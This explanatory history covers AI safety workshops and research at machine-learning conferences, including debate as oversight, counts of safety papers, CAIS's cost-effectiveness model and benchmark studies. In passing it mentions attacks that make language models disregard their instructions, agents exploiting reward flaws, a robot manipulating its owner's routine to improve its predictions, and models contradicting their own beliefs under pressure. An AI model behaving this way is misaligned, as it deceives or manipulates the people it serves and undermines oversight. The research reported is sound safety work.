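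An author who answers these questions honestly may discover that a supposed safety project is mostly a capabilities project, which is a good reason to encourage such analyses. It is less clear that money is the right way to encourage them. A technical paper gains little at an ordinary conference from a page about existential risk, and reviewers may consider it speculation. A prize makes up for that disadvantage, but it also rewards authors who can attach an impressive story to work they did for other reasons, and judges can't check claims about systems that don't exist yet.

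Dividing the prize money limited this danger, because a paper could win a best-paper award without discussing extinction. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro won one of those awards for a study of attacks that make language models disregard their instructions. The risk-analysis prizes were more vulnerable to rhetoric. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments, which gave the judges something to assess, but a well-read author could still meet that requirement with a weak case.

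### Testing debate as a form of oversight

One accepted paper tested a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that two systems could argue for opposing answers while a human judged between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can reach the right answer without knowing everything the systems know. If so, people could get reliable help from systems they don't fully trust.

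In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with human writers in place of AI systems. They used difficult questions about short stories, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In earlier work, the group had produced an argument for each answer, supported by quotations from the story, and found that these arguments didn't help judges. For the new study, they hired professional writers to add a second turn with a rebuttal to each argument. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they defended, 20 cents if it was correct and 75 cents if it was incorrect.

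One question was about an alien ship that had captured a group of people. The correct answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the incorrect answer replaced the master with bounty hunters. The argument for the incorrect answer was that the ship mentioned "masters" who wanted the captives undamaged, as bounty hunters would. The rebuttal was that the story had no bounty hunters.

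The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the better 16. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They answered once after the first round of material and again after the second. In the comparison condition, they saw the quotations without the arguments. They marked their answers on a seven-point scale, where the middle point meant declining to answer. The team also varied the payments, so that it paid to answer only when at least 60% sure in one version and at least 75% sure in the other.

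These were the results after the second round:

| Payment rule and material | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rule, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% rule, with debate | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% rule, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% rule, with debate | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Debate did not help under either rule. Under the 60% rule, judges did slightly worse with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rebuttals made no clear difference. Under the 75% rule, the share of correct answers rose by 4.1 points between the first and second judgments when judges read the debate, and by 3.4 points when they saw only quotations. The change in payments had a larger effect than the arguments, since judges declined to answer far more often when mistakes cost them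 more.

A plausible explanation is that the judges didn't need much help, since they could search the story themselves and got most questions right without any arguments. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, with higher ratings for those supporting correct answers. Parrish and colleagues, who presented the study as a poster at the workshop, limited their conclusion to reading comprehension and left open the possibility that debate would help with highly technical tasks. A person supervising an AI system on a difficult scientific problem might not be able to search for the answer as the judges could.

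Later work by some of the same researchers supports that caution. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues ran longer debates about such stories and gave the judges less access to the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The two studies used different comparisons, so the later one doesn't overturn the earlier result. It suggests that debate is more useful when the judge knows much less than the debaters, which is the situation Irving and colleagues had proposed it for.

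### Was it the first such workshop?

The organizers wrote that, to their knowledge, the workshop was the first at a top machine learning conference to "emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". The claim is defensible but narrow, because earlier workshops at such conferences had discussed the long-term safety of AI. Two of the organizers had worked on such earlier workshops.

Krakovna had helped organize the Safe ML workshop in 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which researchers usually rank with ICML and NeurIPS. One of the workshop's main goals was to bring together the communities working on near-term and long-term safety, according to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). About 100 people attended. The organizers divided the subject into specification, robustness and assurance, which roughly match alignment, robustness and monitoring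 in the 2021 agenda. Systemic safety had no separate section, but the workshop accepted a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for private regulators of AI under government supervision.

Safe ML accepted 35 papers, of which 14 were about adversarial examples and only five about long-term safety or value alignment. In one of the five, David Krueger and colleagues considered a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make its predictions more accurate by waking the owner early every morning. Krueger and colleagues showed experimentally that certain training methods encourage an agent to change its circumstances in this way, and they showed how to prevent it.

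The panelists at Safe ML also discussed an assumption behind the later effort to recruit mainstream researchers. They saw real overlap between near-term and long-term work. For instance, an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for that reward. But they cautioned that solutions to near-term problems might not transfer to similar-looking long-term ones. Krakovna's report uses the terms "long-term safety" and "value alignment" and doesn't mention existential risk, so Safe ML doesn't directly contradict the claim made in 2022. The 2022 workshop named existential risk and offered $50,000 for analyses of it.

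Steinhardt had earlier helped to organize workshops called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at ICML and NeurIPS in 2016 and at ICML in 2017. Their main question, like UDL's, was how far people can trust a learning system outside the conditions in which it was trained.

The phrase "top ML conference" also excludes meetings on AI more generally. SafeAI (2022), a workshop at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's conference that February and March, aimed to combine "short-term and long-term" perspectives on safety. Its organizers included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In July, AISafety (2022), a workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, listed among its topics scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Parrish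 and colleagues presented work on the same problem at NeurIPS five months later.

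## Safety at machine learning conferences after 2022

In 2022, 48 of the 4,998 papers accepted at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR were about AI safety. In 2026 the figure was 999 of 11,979, not counting NeurIPS, which had yet to meet. The counts come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis in which a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019.

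| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICML and ICLR) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

"Safety" here means work on frontier systems and misalignment. Papers on truthfulness, reliability and explainability were classed separately, as were papers on ethics and fairness. Much of what the UDL workshops discussed, such as calibration, probably belongs under reliability, so these figures are a poor measure of how much UDL's own subject grew. A classifier that uses only abstracts may also count a paper as safety work because of how the abstract frames it.

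The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a much wider definition. Its *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions, which includes work on adversarial inputs, distribution shift, noisy data, explainability and bias. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, with annual output up 312%. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022, which means that safety research, broadly defined, had already quadrupled before the chatbot boom.

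Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period there were 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control, meaning ways to contain a model that may be working against its operators. Most of this research is about understanding and training present models. The analysts also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly.

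### Later workshops and their links to the earlier ones

Safety-related workshops are now routine. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists 44 workshops chosen from 247 proposals, including ones on technical AI governance, pluralistic alignment, mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers) and the safety and security of AI agents. Another, on statistical frameworks for uncertainty in agents, covers UDL's old subject. NeurIPS lists a third edition of the workshop on agent safety among those scheduled for December 11 to 13, 2026. Still, only two titles on each list contain the word "safety". None mentions existential risk, and the only one containing "extinction" is for a workshop on AI and science.

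The ICLR 2026 workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* comes closest in scope to a merger of UDL and the ML Safety Workshop. Its topics range from distribution shift and confidence estimation to safety alignment and the auditing of agents. The SoLaR workshop on socially responsible language models, held at NeurIPS 2024, combined safety with social questions. Its program, published as *List of accepted papers*, included Zico Kolter's talk on the robustness of language models and talks on culture and law.

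The main conference program has also covered extreme risks. The outline of *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at NeurIPS 2025, included a part called "AI Safety & Extreme Risks", and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, spoke about a safety argument for a design he calls the Scientist AI. In 2022, the ML Safety Workshop paid authors to discuss such risks.

Other organizers held safety workshops outside the official conference programs. According to *Past Events*, from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, 80 researchers attended the first Alignment Workshop in San Francisco in February 2023, and a second met in New Orleans just before NeurIPS that December. More than 300 people attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, also held before NeurIPS. Hendrycks spoke at the first workshop. His talk, Hendrycks (2023), *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, began with labor replacement,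 persuasive AI and weapons.

CAIS ran at least one more conference workshop, on the safety of AI agents, at NeurIPS in December 2024. It accepted 34 of 51 submissions. It is unclear whether Hendrycks helped organize it, and the 2026 lists give titles without organizers. CAIS also helped host a second Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS 2023, with a new track on attacking language models. More than 125 teams took part, according to CAIS's *AISN #28*.

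SafeBench, a CAIS competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, kept the four-part scheme of 2021. Its categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", the last apparently a new name for systemic safety. This shows continuity within Hendrycks's own organization but is little evidence of adoption elsewhere. The 2026 conference count, for instance, uses its own set of 17 subdomains for safety papers, which includes monitoring, with 53 papers, but not systemic safety.

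Individual papers are a little easier to trace. The CoinRun poster from UDL in 2021 became a main-conference paper and gave the field a standard term. Agent benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo now test for a version of the attacks on a model's instructions that Perez and Ribeiro described at the 2022 workshop. Neither case shows that the later work depended on a workshop, since both problems would have attracted attention anyway once people gave models more tasks.

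UDL's central subjects did not carry over well into safety testing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 of them (81%) test only risks that are already well understood, with fixed triggers. Only five drew on phenomena that researchers had documented elsewhere but safety testers usually neglect, among which they include distribution shift and OOD detection. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety mainly to a pass rate, usually with no estimate of uncertainty. OOD detection is still an active research area, and ETO identified it as a notable cluster of safety research, but it has mostly remained an academic specialty.

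### The Center for AI Safety's estimate of its own programs

CAIS had an ambitious aim for these activities. In a recruitment notice, a forum user named oliver z described a future in which most machine learning researchers would know the case for worrying about AI, and many would work on safety themselves. In July 2023 the center published *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, an attempt to measure progress toward something like this. CAIS had commissioned the underlying models, and Hendrycks gave early guidance and later did some checking, so the organization was judging its own work.

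The estimate covers the 2022 workshop, the first Trojan competition and a social event at the same NeurIPS. David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer organized the social, which NeurIPS (2022) advertised as a "semi-structured social meetup" for people interested in safety. The estimate leaves out a separate day of discussions that week, which Lummis co-organized in partnership with CAIS. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) capped attendance at 100 and quoted praise for editions in 2018 and 2019, so such informal safety gatherings predated all of CAIS's programs.

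The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. For each participant the model computes

$$\text{QARYs} = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,q(t)\,dt$$

where $s$ is the value of the person's job relative to a scientist's, $a$ is ability, $h$ is time spent on research, $r$ is the relevance of the topic, $p$ is productivity, $d$ is a discount for later work and $q$ is the chance of still being in AI after $t$ years. The benefit of a program is the total with it minus the total without it.

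CAIS's introductory example is a program with 100 researchers and a budget of $100,000. The program raises the relevance of their research topics from zero to 0.01 for 60 years, and everything else is set to 1. Each researcher then contributes 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), so the program produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

For the workshop, the model starts from the same 0.6 per person and adds the complications one by one:

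| Step | Benefit in QARYs |
|---|---|
| Expected number of participants | 340 |
| Weights for jobs: a professor counts as 10 scientists, an engineer or PhD student as 0.1 | 710 |
| Estimated relevance of their research, with and without the workshop | 5,200 |
| Productivity, departures from AI and a 20% annual discount | 360 |

The first line implies about 570 participants, since 340 divided by 0.6 is 567. The last step cuts the benefit by a factor of 14, largely because at a 20% discount a year of research ten years away is worth only 11% of one today. With a cost of $110,000, the final 360 QARYs come to about 3,300 per million dollars. The other programs compare as follows:

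| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a talented scientist to study Trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social's figure is hard to believe. The same division gives about 300 attendees, so each would have to produce an extra half-year of scientist-quality safety research because of one evening event. The organizers' rough count also included anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The weight given to professors accounts for some of the figure, and most of the rest comes from the assumed change in relevance. CAIS estimated that change by asking practitioners what they believed participants worked on and how the event might have affected it. CAIS called this "not a robust method" and acknowledged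 that two plausible views about relevance could produce impact estimates that differ more than a thousandfold. It recommended comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group, which would be much better evidence.

On CAIS's own assumptions, the workshop would have been better value with smaller prizes. CAIS evaluated a hypothetical version with $75,000 less in prizes, which would yield 250 QARYs for $35,000. The last $75,000 of prize money therefore added 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average.

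### Other explanations for the growth

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nine days before the ML Safety Workshop met. Dates alone can't separate their effects, but the subjects of the later papers help. Jailbreaks, red-teaming and safeguards for chatbots became large topics once anyone could use a chatbot and see it fail. The share of safety papers also rose most steeply in 2024, when the conferences were accepting work done mostly in 2023 and early 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts the growth of research on large language models from 2019 to 2024 at 886%, and many of the researchers involved would have met safety problems without attending any workshop. CAIS's model was based on only a very slight change in what each participant worked on, far too small to turn 48 papers a year into 999. ChatGPT can't explain the growth before 2023, which took the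 number of conference papers from nine to 48 and quadrupled ETO's broader count.

Company hiring and philanthropic money help explain who could do this work full time. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, and the acknowledgments of 120 papers mention Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. But the share of papers with such backing has shrunk. Five of the nine safety papers of 2019 had a link to a safety organization or funder on the analysts' list. In 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers they could check did, although they estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations. The growth came mainly from researchers outside the established safety groups, the people Hendrycks had hoped to recruit. This is the most encouraging evidence for his strategy, but it is just as consistent with language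 models simply drawing everyone into the field. Much of the broader growth was outside the United States. According to ETO's *AI safety*, American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%.

In 2023 it became respectable to discuss extinction from AI in public. That May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which its *Field Building* lists among past projects alongside the 2022 workshop. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed the statement, and newspapers around the world reported it. A researcher who had never heard of the workshop could now cite Turing Award winners when explaining a concern about existential risk. If the statement had more effect than the workshop, Hendrycks's organization still deserves part of the credit, but for the statement rather than the workshop.

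Earlier research agendas supplied much of the technical content. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was three years old when UDL moved to ICML. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history from 2026, traces reward modeling to 2017 and follows it into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. According to the history, RLHF "won and dissolved into mainstream ML". Much of today's alignment training, the second-largest topic in the conference count, descends from RLHF, which UDL had little to do with. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits efforts to build the field with much of its growth since 2017. However, the organization recommends that work as a career, and it doesn't try to separate the effect of workshops from other causes.

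### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A rising count of safety papers would mean less if many of them were really about making models more capable. Hendrycks had raised this worry in his X-Risk Sheet, and in 2024 he and his colleagues tested it on benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether a model's general ability predicts its score on safety tests. If it does, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to. The paper appeared in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track.

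The method has three steps. Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here $B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and $PC_1$ holds the weights. The resulting capability score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

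Several of the results concern UDL's own topics:

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Calibration of language models, by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration of language models, by root-mean-square error | 20.1% |
| Calibration of image models, by Brier score | 98.5% |
| Calibration of image models, by root-mean-square error | 15.2% |
| ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
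| Resistance to small calculated changes in ImageNet pictures | −41.8% |
| ANLI, sentences written to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |

The two calibration measures disagree because the Brier score contains a second ingredient. If $c$ is a model's confidence and $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is how often it is right at that confidence, the score for its chosen answers is

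$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathrm{acc}(c)-c)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{acc}(c)\,(1-\mathrm{acc}(c))\bigr]$$

and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as a model becomes accurate. Take one model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The root-mean-square error, a close relative of the ECE, uses only the first term and rates them equally.

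In robustness, fixed sets of hard examples now behave like ordinary capability tests, while attacks computed against a model still measure something separate. Hendrycks had helped to create ImageNet-A and ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge whose scores had an 82.2% correlation with capability. The criticism in Ren and colleagues' paper therefore applied to some of his own earlier work, though it was harsher on other people's. They concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined closely track capability, and called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Because established benchmarks were lacking, they did not test anomaly detection, Trojans or transparency, which make up a large part of both UDL and the monitoring area. Their estimate of half is also a share of benchmarks, so it does not apply directly to the 999 papers of 2026.

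Ren and colleagues also warned that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and the 2022 prizes created the same incentive.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarized the findings on a forum. A reader called shash42 objected that the correlations depend on which models one picks. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety scores can rise together without measuring the same thing. In reply, adamk, speaking only for himself, agreed that the correlations don't reveal anything intrinsic about a benchmark, but defended them as a first step toward finding the problems that will persist as models grow.

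A later study supports the objection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Across the first nine models, the ability to recognize harmless records correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The choice of metric also mattered, as it had for calibration. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on R-Judge's headline score, and five of the 21 real models scored lower.

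Some researchers followed the recommendation to design tests that separate safety from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which CAIS helped to create, establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, factual accuracy correlated 87.3% with training compute, but larger models were not reliably more honest, and none of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes capability and safety in agents as only partly correlated, and reports that training specifically for safe behavior reduced vulnerability considerably more than greater capability would predict.
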